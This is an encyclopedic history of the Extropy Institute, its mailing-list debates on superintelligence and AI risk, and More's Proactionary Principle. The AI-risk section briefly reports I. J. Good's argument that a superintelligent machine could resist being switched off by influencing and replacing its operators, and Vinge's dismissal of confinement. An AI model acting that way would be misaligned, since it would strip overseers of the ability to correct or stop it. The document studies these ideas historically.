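# The Extropy Institute and the Proactionary Principle

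## The Extropy Institute from its founding to its closure

The Extropy Institute was a small American nonprofit that promoted transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. Max More, a British-born philosopher, and Tom Bell, who wrote under the name T.O. Morrow, built it around their magazine *Extropy*, whose first issue appeared in 1988. The institute published the magazine, hosted an email list and held five conferences in California before its board closed it in 2006. Its last large project was the Proactionary Principle, More's rule that people should be presumed free to innovate and that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should justify the restriction.

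The word "transhumanism" is older than the group. According to Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, the biologist Julian Huxley wrote an essay with that title in 1956, but he imagined humans transcending themselves while remaining human. More's 1990 essay in *Extropy* gave the word a more radical sense, a class of philosophies that guide people towards a posthuman condition in which they no longer age and are free of other constraints that evolution built into them.

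Bell coined "extropy" in January 1988 as the opposite of entropy. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* traces the word to a 1983 Star Trek novel by Diane Duane, an earlier use that Bell apparently didn't know about. More used it for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. Early definitions called extropy "a measure" of such things, which made it sound like a physical quantity. More later conceded in the FAQ that this wording may have misled people. Extropy is a metaphor for a set of values, and nobody can measure it. He added that extropy does not always require less entropy, since life depends on the sun burning its fuel, which is an entropic process.

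Two other ideas also recur in the group's writing: superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field, and the Singularity, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's term for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future hard or impossible to predict. Not every extropian found the idea of the Singularity useful, but many expected something like it soon. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) reports an early 2002 poll of extropians in which the average respondent expected the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future to come in 2017.

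### Three founding dates

More was born Max O'Connor and took the name More to signal his aim of constant self-improvement. He studied at Oxford, helped pioneer cryonics (the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival) in England, and moved to the University of Southern California for a doctorate in philosophy. There he met Bell, a fellow graduate student. According to the essay *The Extropian Creed*, they published fifty copies of the first issue of *Extropy* in August or September 1988.

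Sources disagree about when the institute was founded. The FAQ gives 1988, but that is the year the magazine began. The board's closing letter, Extropy Institute's *Next Steps* (2006), gives 1990, as does *The Subculture*, a history that describes a community growing at the time from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred. But More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, described a tax-exempt educational corporation "founded in 1992", and Hughes also gives that year.

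The magazine helps to reconcile the founding dates. Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page that lists the contents of most issues, shows that issue 9 contained version 2.0 of the group's principles and an article by More announcing the institute's launch. A copy of version 2.01 on the Lifeboat Foundation's site is dated 7 August 1992 and lists More as the institute's executive director. The most likely sequence is therefore a magazine in 1988, an informal organisation in 1990, and a public launch with legal incorporation in 1992.

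The details of how the institute was set up were obscure even to people close to the group. In September 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, asked the email list who had founded and funded the institute and how it had incorporated (Yudkowsky, 1999, *History of ExI and Foresight?*). He hinted that he had an organisation of his own in mind, and the following year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

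### The Principles of Extropy

Max More first published the principles in the magazine's sixth issue in 1990 and kept revising them. The largest revision came between version 2.6 (1995) and version 3.0, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), which he subtitled "A Transhumanist Declaration".

| Version 2.6 (1995) | Version 3.0 (1998) | Content in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | More intelligence and wisdom, an indefinite lifespan, the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits, expansion into space |
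| Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation | Continual moral, intellectual and physical self-improvement, including biological and neurological augmentation |
| Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism | Action fuelled by positive expectations, in place of blind faith or pessimism |
| Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology | Science and technology as means to transcend "natural" limits |
| Spontaneous Order | Open Society | Freedom of speech, action and experiment; the rule of law; decentralised power |
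| (no separate principle) | Self-Direction | Independent thinking, individual freedom, personal responsibility, respect for others |
| (no separate principle) | Rational Thinking | Reason over blind faith, questioning over dogma, openness to criticism |

Much of the text in the two added principles came from Self-Transformation, where More had written it in 1995, but he rewrote the political content.

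"Spontaneous order" is the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that order can arise from many people's separate choices without a central planner. In 1995 More wrote that the free market embodied this principle and that society was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system of power shared among autonomous agents. In the 1998 text he wrote that extropians could pursue their goals in many kinds of open society, though not in theocracies or authoritarian or totalitarian systems, and that they did not treat any particular economic structure as an ultimate end.

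More's smaller edits also reduced the libertarian emphasis. He changed "market-mediated environmentalism" to "non-coercive environmentalism". In the 1995 version, extropians resisted people who used "the institutionalized coercion of the State" to impose their judgments about the safety of self-experimentation. In 1998 More kept the objection to coercion but removed the reference to the State. He also removed Jan Narveson's *The Libertarian Idea* from the reading list and added Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, but kept Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* among the ten books he recommended first.

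"Open society" replaced "spontaneous order" in the principles within about a year of November 1997, earlier than the 2000 date Hughes gives. More was still listing Spontaneous Order that November, in a transitional set of six principles that also included Self-Ownership, and version 3.0, which made the change, has a 1998 copyright notice.

Hughes, a sociologist who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, gives three reasons for this: hostile press, the arrival of less libertarian Europeans, and More's own philosophical development. Hughes himself wanted transhumanism to shed its libertarian roots. In the document, More thanked Nick Bostrom, among others, for comments on the drafts, which fits the European part of Hughes's explanation. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, had just organised the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) as a politically broader alternative.

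The members' politics changed less than the text did. Early issues of the magazine had carried More's "Deep Anarchy" and Bell's "Privately Produced Law", and in the 2002 poll 56% of respondents still called themselves libertarians or anarchists. The institute's later FAQ accepted a wider range of political views than the institute had in 1995, but still favored markets. It described the fit between extropy and politics as "loose, but not infinitely so", allowed for government subsidy of basic science, and ruled out socialists, fascists and theocrats.

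### Magazine, list and conferences

*Extropy* had seventeen printed issues between 1988 and 1996. It began as fifty copies and became a glossy magazine sold in major bookstores. It covered life extension, nanotechnology, digital money and private law. Three of its articles show how contributors reasoned about minds and machines.

Robin Hanson's "Idea Futures", in issue 8, proposed that people bet on disputed factual claims. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if a claim turns out to be true. A price of thirty cents is in effect an estimate that the claim has a 30% chance of being true. Anyone who knows better can profit by trading, and anyone who bluffs loses money, so Hanson expected the price to be a more honest consensus than experts produce when they lose nothing by being wrong. At the institute's 1995 conference, David McFadzean, Ken Kittlitz and Duane Hewitt presented a version that ran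 on the web.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in "Pigs in Cyberspace" (issue 10) that humans who moved into a computed world would fare badly there. They would bring simulated bodies and habits of thought suited to life on Earth, and artificial minds without these handicaps would outpace them. To compete, the humans would have to replace one part of themselves after another, until little that was human remained.

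Hanson's "If Uploads Come First", in issue 13 of the magazine, discussed uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Engineers might copy a brain piece by piece without understanding how the whole thinks, so uploads could arrive before anyone knew how to design an AI. Hanson was mainly concerned with the economic effects. A copy of a skilled worker would cost little more than the hardware, copies would multiply as long as they could earn enough to cover their costs, and competition would push wages down towards the cost of running one more copy.

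The journal's move from print to the web went badly. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, promised the first online issue for July 1997, but by November he had moved the date to the end of that month. The Extropy Institute later said on its publications page that the online journal was down and "might return in 2006".

The Extropians email list, where members debated daily, began in 1991 and drew thousands of subscribers over the following decade. Hughes observed that most people who thought of themselves as extropians had never met another in person. Those who wanted to could attend the Extro conferences.

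| Conference | Date and place | Theme | Keynote speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extro 1 | 30 April–1 May 1994, Sunnyvale | Transhumanist thought | Hans Moravec, "The Age of Robots" |
| Extro 2 | 17–18 June 1995, Santa Monica | Transhumanist thought | Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer at MIT |
| Extro 3 | 9–10 August 1997, San Jose | The future of the body and brain; future infrastructure | Eric Drexler, nanotechnology theorist |
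| Extro 4 | 7–8 August 1999, Berkeley | Life extension and genetic engineering | Max More |
| Extro 5 | 15–17 June 2001, San Jose | Shaping Things to Come | Ray Kurzweil, "The Singularity Is Near" |

The Extropy Institute's conference page lists 20 April as the start of Extro 1, almost certainly a misprint for 30 April, since 30 April and 1 May 1994 fell on a weekend. The conferences covered a broad range of subjects. Speakers at Extro 4 included Vinge and laboratory biologists who study ageing, such as Judith Campisi and Cynthia Kenyon. AI was a regular topic. At Extro 3, Minsky, Hanson and others debated whether its onset would be gradual or a Singularity, and at Extro 5 Yudkowsky sat on a panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence".

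The conference's tone changed over the years, and by 2001 the organisers were describing it as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against critics of biotechnology and against calls to relinquish some research, such as the computer scientist Bill Joy's. An online summit in 2004 continued that campaign, targeting the precautionary principle and President Bush's bioethics council.

### Members and money

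The institute never had much money. In March 1997 a year's membership cost $30 in the United States. More had raised the fee to $95 by November, with a $30 rate for students and a benefactor tier at $500 a year for three years. Members received a newsletter and discounts on events. In August 1997, 165 people attended Extro 3.

Three years later some members were complaining that they got little for their dues. More (2000) replied in *ExI memberships* that the institute had "extremely limited funds" and that he had not been its employee for quite some time and was working for a consulting firm. Volunteers were taking over, with E. Shaun Russell handling memberships and others still building a member database. More offered a free extra year to anyone who had missed Extro 4 and felt short-changed, and he hoped for an organisation that would "not depend so much on me".

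### The closure in 2006

On 3 May 2006 the institute's president, the artist Natasha Vita-More, More's wife, announced its closure on the email list. Vita-More (2006) wrote in *Extropy Institute's Future* that the board considered the mission "essentially completed" and had voted unanimously to close. The website would become a library of transhumanism.

She presented the decision as the result of a Strategic Plan for 2006, in which the board had weighed the institute's future, though her letter did not list the factors the board considered. The plan's main conclusion, according to the letter, was that the Proactionary Principle had the most potential to be of service of all the institute's ideas, and the board's next step was to spread it worldwide.

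Vita-More named three goals: to develop a philosophy, to encourage debate about improving the human condition, and to build a culture for activists. None of these has a clear end point, so the claim that the mission was complete is hard to test. *Chapter's End*, a post on the blog Fight Aging! whose writer had come to life-extension advocacy through the institute's forums, agreed that the institute had achieved its original aims, because radical life extension had moved from small discussion groups to the evening news. But the post also said that the institute's era had really ended a few years earlier, when it became clear that it would not attempt the kind of expansion that the Foresight Nanotech Institute had managed.

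The institute's record supports his claim. By 2006 the magazine was offline and there had been no Extro conference for five years. A sixth was being planned, according to the FAQ, but it does not appear in the closing letter's list of achievements. Lack of money probably contributed to the closure, though More's admission about funds dates from 2000 and nobody on the board cited money as a reason for closing.

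The evidence that competition from the WTA contributed to the closure is more circumstantial. Bostrom's association had given transhumanists who disliked the extropians' politics an alternative, and by 2006 libertarians were treating it as the main rival. The writer Simon Young used the comments on the *Fight Aging!* post to advertise a new "World Transhumanist Society" for people who rejected what he saw as the WTA's socialism.

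## Superintelligence and AI risk on the Extropians mailing list

Extropians did most of their arguing about AI by email. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a March 2026 post introducing a search tool for the archive, counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over about eight years, or roughly 45 a day. The total is 256,000 when the successor list, extropy-chat, is included. Members also wrote about Mars, cryonics, morality and politics. They included Hanson, Bostrom, Drexler, Minsky and Yudkowsky, as well as Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, and Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who each designed a forerunner of Bitcoin.

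Early subscribers agreed to keep their discussions private, so the public record starts several years after the list did. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, wrote that the private period ended in 1998. Readers pointed out that the archive has messages from 1996 and 1997, and he replied that he had probably got the year wrong. Dai posted a copy of the archive that search engines could index. After the original list ran into technical trouble, the members rebuilt it as extropy-chat. One subscriber who posted on both believed that most of the frequent posters had moved to the new list.

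The public archive has a gap before 1996, so nobody can use it to establish who first raised an idea on the list. It is much better evidence of how members argued, and three of their disputes continue today.

### Would superintelligence be good by default?

*Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), posted on 18 November 1996, told the list about two essays that Yudkowsky, then seventeen, had put on the web. One argued that humans cannot comprehend anything smarter than themselves, and offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The other argued that any simple enhancement of the human mind must be a net evolutionary disadvantage, because evolution would otherwise have made it already.

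Some members thought the idea of a Singularity sounded like religion. One wrote that there was no heaven and would be no Singularity, and that a good posthuman future would take critical thinking and hard work. Another complaint was that the concept invited cultishness and passivity. Yudkowsky (1996) replied on 2 December in *Re: Singularity-worship*, addressing "my good Lyle and More", evidently Lyle Burkhead and Max More.

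He classed intelligence enhancement, nanotechnology and AI as "pre-Singularity" problems that people should work on now. The "post-Singularity" problems, which needed answers only so far as they affected present action, were whether the Singularity would be a good thing and whether the "Powers" (Vinge's word for superintelligent beings) would be ethical. He answered "almost certainly" to the first and "of course" to the second.

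To support the claim that minds smarter than ours would solve everything, Yudkowsky gave an example from his own life. While taking Prozac, which he said switched off his creativity, he spent days writing a program that simulated the Game of Life, and it kept crashing. After his abilities returned, he fixed it, simplified it and doubled its speed in about fifteen minutes. He asked readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times. The example concerns only competence and gives no reason to think that a more capable mind would care about people, which is what his critics needed him to show.

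Yudkowsky later agreed that he had been wrong. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a message to the separate SL4 list, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote of having been "so mistaken earlier in my life about the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). He traced the mistake to an older argument with his parents and others, who had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and in defending himself against it he became too ready to believe that intelligence would make machines benevolent.

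In the same message he withdrew the claim that nobody can predict anything about a superintelligence. He wrote that he had believed it when intelligence was "a sacred mystery" to him. He now argued that anyone who sets a safe AI in motion must already have made a strong, if abstract, prediction about its effects. This overturned his 1996 classification, because the machine's builders now had to settle its ethics beforehand. He also thought that a "Friendly AI", one that reliably preserves humane life, was harder to build than a self-improving AI without that property, and that somebody had to build the Friendly AI first.

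### Could anyone steer it?

A member who signed himself den Otter had drawn a practical conclusion much earlier. In September 1998 he argued that only a handful of people understood the coming changes, that most of them were transhumanists, and that this gave the movement an enormous edge. He said they should watch the relevant technologies, get rich by any effective means and set up their own research facility to turn humans into superintelligences by gradually augmenting and uploading them, rather than starting from AIs. He wrote that whoever finished first could "command the future".

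Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, rejected nearly all of this. He argued that Extropians had no money or power, and that all working together would only slow things down. He thought the world was unstable and could fall into one of two stable states, either a Singularity or extinction through nuclear or nanotechnological war. Even with the complete source code of a seed AI (his term for an AI designed to improve its own design repeatedly), he wrote, he could not command the future and could at most choose among possibilities that already existed.

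He had three objections to augmenting humans first. It was too slow, since neurological enhancement would take at least a decade and had to begin in infancy. He trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs. And the first enhanced humans would build AIs anyway, because designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one.

Four days later he explained the difference in speed to Finney, who had pointed out that the Singularity in one of Vinge's novels seems to come from people merging into a group mind. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that human enhancement is a two-stage cycle in which people improve the technology and the technology then improves people. Each round takes years, while an AI that rewrites itself needs only one stage. In 1996 he had put the technologies in the opposite order, with human enhancement first and AI last, because he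 doubted that an unenhanced human could design an AI.

His case against control was weaker than his case about speed. He wrote that the starting conditions of a Singularity could have a lasting effect only through "unstable forms of insanity" that shielded the AI from the truth. This follows only if an AI that sees the world accurately will discard the goals its makers gave it and arrive at the right ones, which is again the belief in default benevolence. If a capable AI keeps the goals it starts with, the starting conditions matter more than anything else, and by 2004 he held this position himself. Den Otter was therefore right that the first builders' choices would matter, though he never showed why an uplifted human would be a safe ruler.

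In June 1999, list members discussed whether people could watch a Singularity from a safe distance. One writer replied in *Re: Interesting Pieces of the Future* that even the next galaxy would not be far enough. The writer reasoned that if cautious aliens had escaped their own Singularities by keeping their distance, they would have spread through the universe and humans would have seen them. The writer thought it less absurd, though still impractical, to leave humanity on Earth and run the AI in the asteroid belt.

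### How fast would it come?

To focus the discussion, Hanson asked the list to spend two weeks in September 1998 examining only Vinge's idea of the Singularity, and he forwarded Vinge's replies. Hanson and More disputed Vinge's timing. Vinge had suggested that computers would run simulations faster than human brains can, and that the resulting speed-up would look vertical to humans.

Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors doing the thinking, and he raised two objections. Progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and over the past century computers had become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney answered that there might be a threshold, and that computers were still a tiny part of the world's total thinking power. Hanson replied that even if computers came to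 dominate the total and kept improving at the current rate, the economy might double every two years, which is very fast, but he doubted it was as fast as Vinge had in mind.

Vinge then reduced his claim to two points. Superhuman intelligence was plausible within some years if progress continued, and the progress it brought would be harder to understand than past advances. Asked to bet, he ranked a very hard takeoff through finely distributed computing as most likely, followed by no Singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Hanson, who had hoped for a testable analysis, gave up. He thought Vinge's concept seemed to amount to big changes when superhumans arrive.

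Yudkowsky had made a more definite argument. If computers reached human level and a team of them took two years to double computer speed, the team would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total, at which point computing power would become infinite.

Hanson asked what the doubling time was supposed to depend on. If it depended on all human thought, it should have shortened as the world's population tripled after 1930, but it had not. If it depended only on hardware research, doubling the number of researchers next year should halve the doubling time, and nobody expected that. Damien Sullivan, another member, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. This feedback had so far produced exponential growth, and he saw no reason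 for it to turn explosive.

Yudkowsky conceded that his model was an illustration and not a technical argument, and relied instead on the design of the seed AI. *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Hanson, 1998) quotes and answers his refusal to reason by analogy with other kinds of growth. Yudkowsky argued that a seed AI improves itself, whereas evolution is a separate process from the humans it improves. He expected the AI to progress through sudden jumps and bottlenecks, as he thought the field of AI had, with a few major successes such as neural networks and EURISKO (a program by Douglas Lenat that discovered new heuristics) among many failures.

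Hanson made three replies:

- If half a dozen big insights explained most progress in AI, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. This was plainly false, so a great deal of progress must consist of small insights that take years to accumulate. Lenat himself had drawn that lesson from EURISKO and gone on to collect everyday knowledge piece by piece.
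- Self-improvement was not new. Cultures choose what to teach their young and so change themselves.
- Past breakthroughs had raised the rate of growth but had not caused a sudden leap in its level. The number of Cro-Magnons did not grow a hundredfold in a few years. History gave some support to faster growth in future, but very little to "AI gods in a few weeks".

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what counts as evidence about a machine that does not exist yet. Hanson wanted a record of similar processes. Yudkowsky thought that no process was similar enough and relied instead on confidence in his own design. He told the list that with computing power equal to one human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a mind with transhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Burkhead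 (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that the doubling of transistors on a chip did not mean that intelligence was doubling. He accepted that positive feedback might produce something transhuman but denied that it had to run away.

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in November 2008, when Hanson opened with the example of companies whose tools help improve other tools, in cycles that already contribute to economic growth. Events since then have not clearly favored either man. By late 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of the research that produces their successors, which is the loop Yudkowsky described. But they reached that point over years and through many successive models, which looks more like Hanson's view. Hanson's one-page test also gives a mixed result. A few pages can describe the basic design of a language model, but the model gets its knowledge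 from the vast number of small insights in an enormous quantity of human writing.

### Forecasts from 1995 and 1999

Issue 15 of *Extropy*, in 1995, carried "Future Forecasts" by seven people, whom Reboil lists as Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge, Eric Drexler, FM-2030, Mark Miller, Max More and Nick Szabo. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) revisits these forecasts, which included dates for indefinite biological lifespans and for self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids, neither of which exists in late 2026.

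Finney was more sceptical about long-awaited technologies. Finney (1999), in *Re: Paths to Uploading*, observed that fusion, AI and space colonisation had all been twenty years away since the 1950s, while the internet had transformed the world unexpectedly. He predicted that nanotechnology would remain twenty years off, although players of a forecasting game expected it in the early 2020s. He thought AI would also "stay at the horizon", and had more hope for biotechnology. He was right to doubt the game's date for nanotechnology but wrong about AI, which by late 2026 was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, someone who joined in the late 1990s recalls finding the group's timelines unrealistically optimistic and says that recent progress in AI has made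 rapid change easier to believe in.

### The paperclip example

The best-known illustration of AI risk is a machine that turns everything into paperclips. It destroys people without hating them, because it can use their matter for its trivial goal. Yudkowsky used paperclips on the extropians list in March 2003, to describe a hostile AI that had enormous computing ability and no other human quality. The same year Bostrom published "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in which a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then parts of space into factories. The post and the paper appeared too close together to show who thought of the example first.

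By December 2004 Yudkowsky could use the paperclip example without explaining it. Justin Corwin, another SL4 member, had written an essay on how to present AI to investors and wanted to express what AI was likely to do "for us". Yudkowsky interrupted the sentence before "for us" with "Turn the solar system into paperclips", then added that the "for us" part would take a little more work. The joke depends on a distinction between intelligence and good intentions, which he had rejected in 1996.

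A related worry dates to 1970, when the British statistician I. J. Good imagined machines outliving humanity and running a complex society that was pointless because nobody conscious was left to take an interest in it.

### What passed on from the list

The clearest link between the mailing list and later work on AI safety is the people involved. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to speed up the arrival of AI, as he had urged in 1996, and it became an organisation devoted to making AI safe only as he changed his mind.

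The link between the list and Bostrom's work is less direct. Members were already discussing his "singleton thesis", the idea that the world will end up with a single power at the top, in September 1998, when Mitchell Porter announced that he had settled the main questions about the Singularity by flipping a coin and that the thesis was correct. Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. But he was also developing his ideas in academic papers. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997), he proposed a kind of philosophy whose aim is prediction, and he was still revising the paper in September 1998. Because he was working in both places at once, the dates can't establish whether a given idea came from the list or from his academic work.

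Muehlhauser documents that several of the arguments had been in print for decades. Good described machines designing better machines in 1959 and wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving humans. In 1970 he explained that people could not count on switching off such a machine, because it could influence who its operators were and then replace them. In 1982 he considered building the machine first and asking it to solve ethics afterwards, which is close to what Yudkowsky told the list in 1996. Moravec argued in 1988 that humanity should rush towards intelligent machines despite the danger because it faced other dangers too, much as Yudkowsky later argued against den Otter. In 1993 Vinge dismissed the idea of confining a superintelligence.

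This is a reason to qualify the claim in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* (Evans, 2022) that today's AI-risk and effective altruism movements grew from a teenage prodigy joining a mailing list. The people came from the list, but most of the central ideas originated elsewhere. On the list, those ideas met years of daily objections from people who took them seriously, which Good never had. Tabarrok was surprised by how much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk the list's members had already covered in 1996.

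### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, see the inheritance as harmful. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), they group transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism as one family of ideologies. They argue that these ideologies descend from twentieth-century eugenics, motivate the race to build general AI, and let developers claim to be benefiting humanity while their systems harm marginalised groups.

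The archive contains evidence for part of this. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a message he had sent to the list in the 1990s, in which he wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He called the message disgusting and repudiated it. Critics objected that the apology left open whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Michael Lorrey also expressed contempt in the debate about Vinge, contrasting the list's imagination with that of "the average tribal bushman" and writing of people living "a near-animal existence". The novelist Damien Broderick mocked him for it.

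James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had answered an earlier version of the critique in 2023, comparing it to a conspiracy theory and saying that it ignored a long left-wing tradition of hope in technology. Their objection is strongest against the idea of a single programme. When den Otter divided humanity into the few who understood and everyone else, Yudkowsky told him that sorting mortals by intelligence was as silly as sorting rocks. List members disagreed about whether to build AI before enhancing humans and whether anyone could control it, and they still do. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a 2026 debate in which Yudkowsky treated advanced AI as a threat to human existence, while other participants stressed the danger of not building it.

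## What the Proactionary Principle says and how it works

The Proactionary Principle mainly addresses the danger of not building a technology. Max More wrote it in 2004 to replace the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protective measures before scientists have established a harm. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) compares this change to a trial in which a technology is presumed innocent until its opponents prove it guilty, rather than guilty until its supporters prove it innocent.

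### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", it bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A government can still decline to act because the threat is minor or the measure costs too much, and nobody has to prove that a new activity is safe.

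The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a meeting that the Science and Environmental Health Network, an American advocacy group, sponsored in Racine, Wisconsin, in January 1998. The meeting's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if some causal links are "not fully established scientifically". It sets no minimum for how serious the harm must be and no limit on cost, and it places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

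In *The Proactionary Principle*, Max More sorted versions of the precautionary principle by whether the harm must be serious or irreversible, whether the measures must be cost-effective, and how much evidence of a causal link is required. He judged every version to be skewed against progress, but his criticisms fit the Wingspread version much better than the Rio version.

More also made the Wingspread statement, which he misdated to 1999, look stricter than it is. He left out the word "fully", so the statement seems to cover harms with no established causal link as well as those with an incomplete one. He also omitted the sentences that follow, in which the participants asked for an open and democratic process that includes affected parties and examines all the alternatives, "including no action". He later added very similar requirements to his own principle. He quoted an even stricter version,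 under which nobody may develop a new technology until scientists prove it harmless, but didn't name anyone who had proposed it.

Turner (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, criticized Wingspread for a different reason. It doesn't specify who pays for precaution, what counts as a threat, how much precaution is too much, or what to do when human health and the environment conflict. The European Commission had already dealt with part of this problem. Holbrook and Briggle point out that in 2000 it required precautionary measures to be proportionate, consistent and non-discriminatory, and told officials to weigh costs and benefits and keep following the science. The Commission's version therefore included several of the checks that More found missing.

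### The Vital Progress Summit

More developed his alternative around the Vital Progress Summit, which the institute held online from 15 to 29 February 2004 with Vita-More as chair. Its immediate target was *Beyond Therapy*, an October 2003 report in which President Bush's bioethics council, led by the physician and philosopher Leon Kass, raised doubts about using biotechnology for purposes other than healing, such as extending life. In *Caution and the Way Forward*, More (2004) traced Kass's position to a "deep metaphysical and existential anxiety" about change, which he also saw in the political theorist Francis Fukuyama and in the more extreme users of the precautionary principle. In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, Kurzweil (2004) conceded more to the other side, calling technology a "double-edged sword" that had brought new dangers along with longer lives.

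The day before the summit opened, Extropy Institute (2004) announced that it would produce a "ProActionary Statement" against both the council's report and the precautionary principle. More later wrote that the principle emerged from the summit's discussions. The participants may have shaped its content, but the institute had already chosen its name and targets. Version 1.0 followed in May 2004 as a draft for public comment.

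In it More made six charges against the precautionary principle:

- Its users assume the worst case for a new technology and assume that refraining from it is safe.
- They draw attention away from established dangers, especially natural ones such as infection and famine.
- They treat regulation as harmless, although rules that hold back an economy lower living standards and so damage health.
- They ignore the benefits of technology and favor nature over humanity. People fear synthetic chemicals, for example, when almost all their exposure to dangerous chemicals comes from natural ones.
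- They shift the burden of proof onto innovators and portray them as reckless.
- They depart from the common law, which makes people liable for the injuries they cause in proportion to the foreseeable risk. Precaution works more like an injunction that no court has examined.

In *The Perils of Precaution*, More (2010) expanded the list to ten, adding objections such as that the precautionary principle is vague and gives regulators opportunities for corruption. His best evidence concerns crops. For decades breeders have exposed plants to radiation or toxic chemicals to produce random mutations, and they have brought between one and two thousand of the resulting varieties to market with almost no regulation. Regulators scrutinise gene-splicing far more heavily, although it is more precise. More took this as a case of favouring nature over humanity. Since irradiating seeds is hardly natural,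 the difference in treatment is better evidence of a bias towards familiar technologies over new ones.

### The steps of a decision

More meant the principle to work as a procedure, which starts by placing the burden of proof on those who propose a restriction. If they can't justify it, the technology goes ahead, so the rule matters most when evidence is scarce. Holbrook and Briggle use More's own image of innovators as people who spread seeds to explain how the precautionary and proactionary approaches differ in timing. A precautionary regulator inspects the seeds before anyone sows them, while More would let people sow, then inspect the flowers and weed where necessary.

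Decision makers next estimate the risks, using the available science and not public fear. More wanted them to use an explicit forecasting method, publish it, choose disinterested experts and have a review panel audit the result. In *Proactionary Nano-Policy*, a July 2005 talk on nanotechnology, More (2006) recommended Scott Armstrong's *Principles of Forecasting*, a survey of which methods are reliable for which kinds of problem. He also wanted organisations to appoint a devil's advocate for every major decision to prepare and present the case against the proposal. The institute had not followed this advice at its own summit, where the keynote speakers were meant to "counter" the council's report, according to a press release (Extropy Institute, 2004).

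The third step is to count opportunity costs, the benefits people lose when someone delays or abandons a technology. Decision makers list all reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing, and estimate the risks of whatever people would use instead. They include effects that are indirect or spread thinly over many people, and they give natural risks the same weight as technological ones.

According to More, regulators neglect these losses because the public judges their mistakes unevenly. Approving a harmful drug makes front-page news, but nobody complains when a regulator blocks a useful one, because the patients it would have saved can't be identified. This explanation is plausible, but More chose a poor example. He said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came under severe criticism over thalidomide, which caused birth defects. The FDA had actually refused to approve the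 drug, and President Kennedy gave an award to Frances Kelsey, the reviewer who held it back.

Decision makers may consider a restriction only then, and only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". Max More gave no figure for either. If the technology also has benefits, they discount the harm according to how feasible it is for people to adapt to it. A side effect that doctors can treat therefore counts for less than an equally common one that they can't.

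A restriction that passes this test must be proportionate to the probable harm. More's example of a disproportionate restriction is the FDA's response to a patient's death in a gene therapy trial in 1999. He said the response set the field back by years, and he would have preferred better informed consent or additional safeguards. In the 2005 talk he also listed substitutes for government restriction, such as industry standards, public scorecards and pressure from socially responsible investment funds.

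More ranked competing risks by several criteria. Threats to human health come before threats to the environment alone, "within reasonable limits". Immediate threats come before distant ones, proven before hypothetical, more certain before less certain, and irreversible before temporary. Econlib (2007), in a blog post that welcomed the principle, singled out the preference for proven threats and the equal treatment of natural and technological risks as its best parts. The ranking answers one of Turner's questions about Wingspread, what to do when health and the environment conflict. But More gave the criteria no weights, so a decision maker has to settle conflicts between them. For example, a harm that is irreversible but also distant and hypothetical comes first by one criterion and last by two others.

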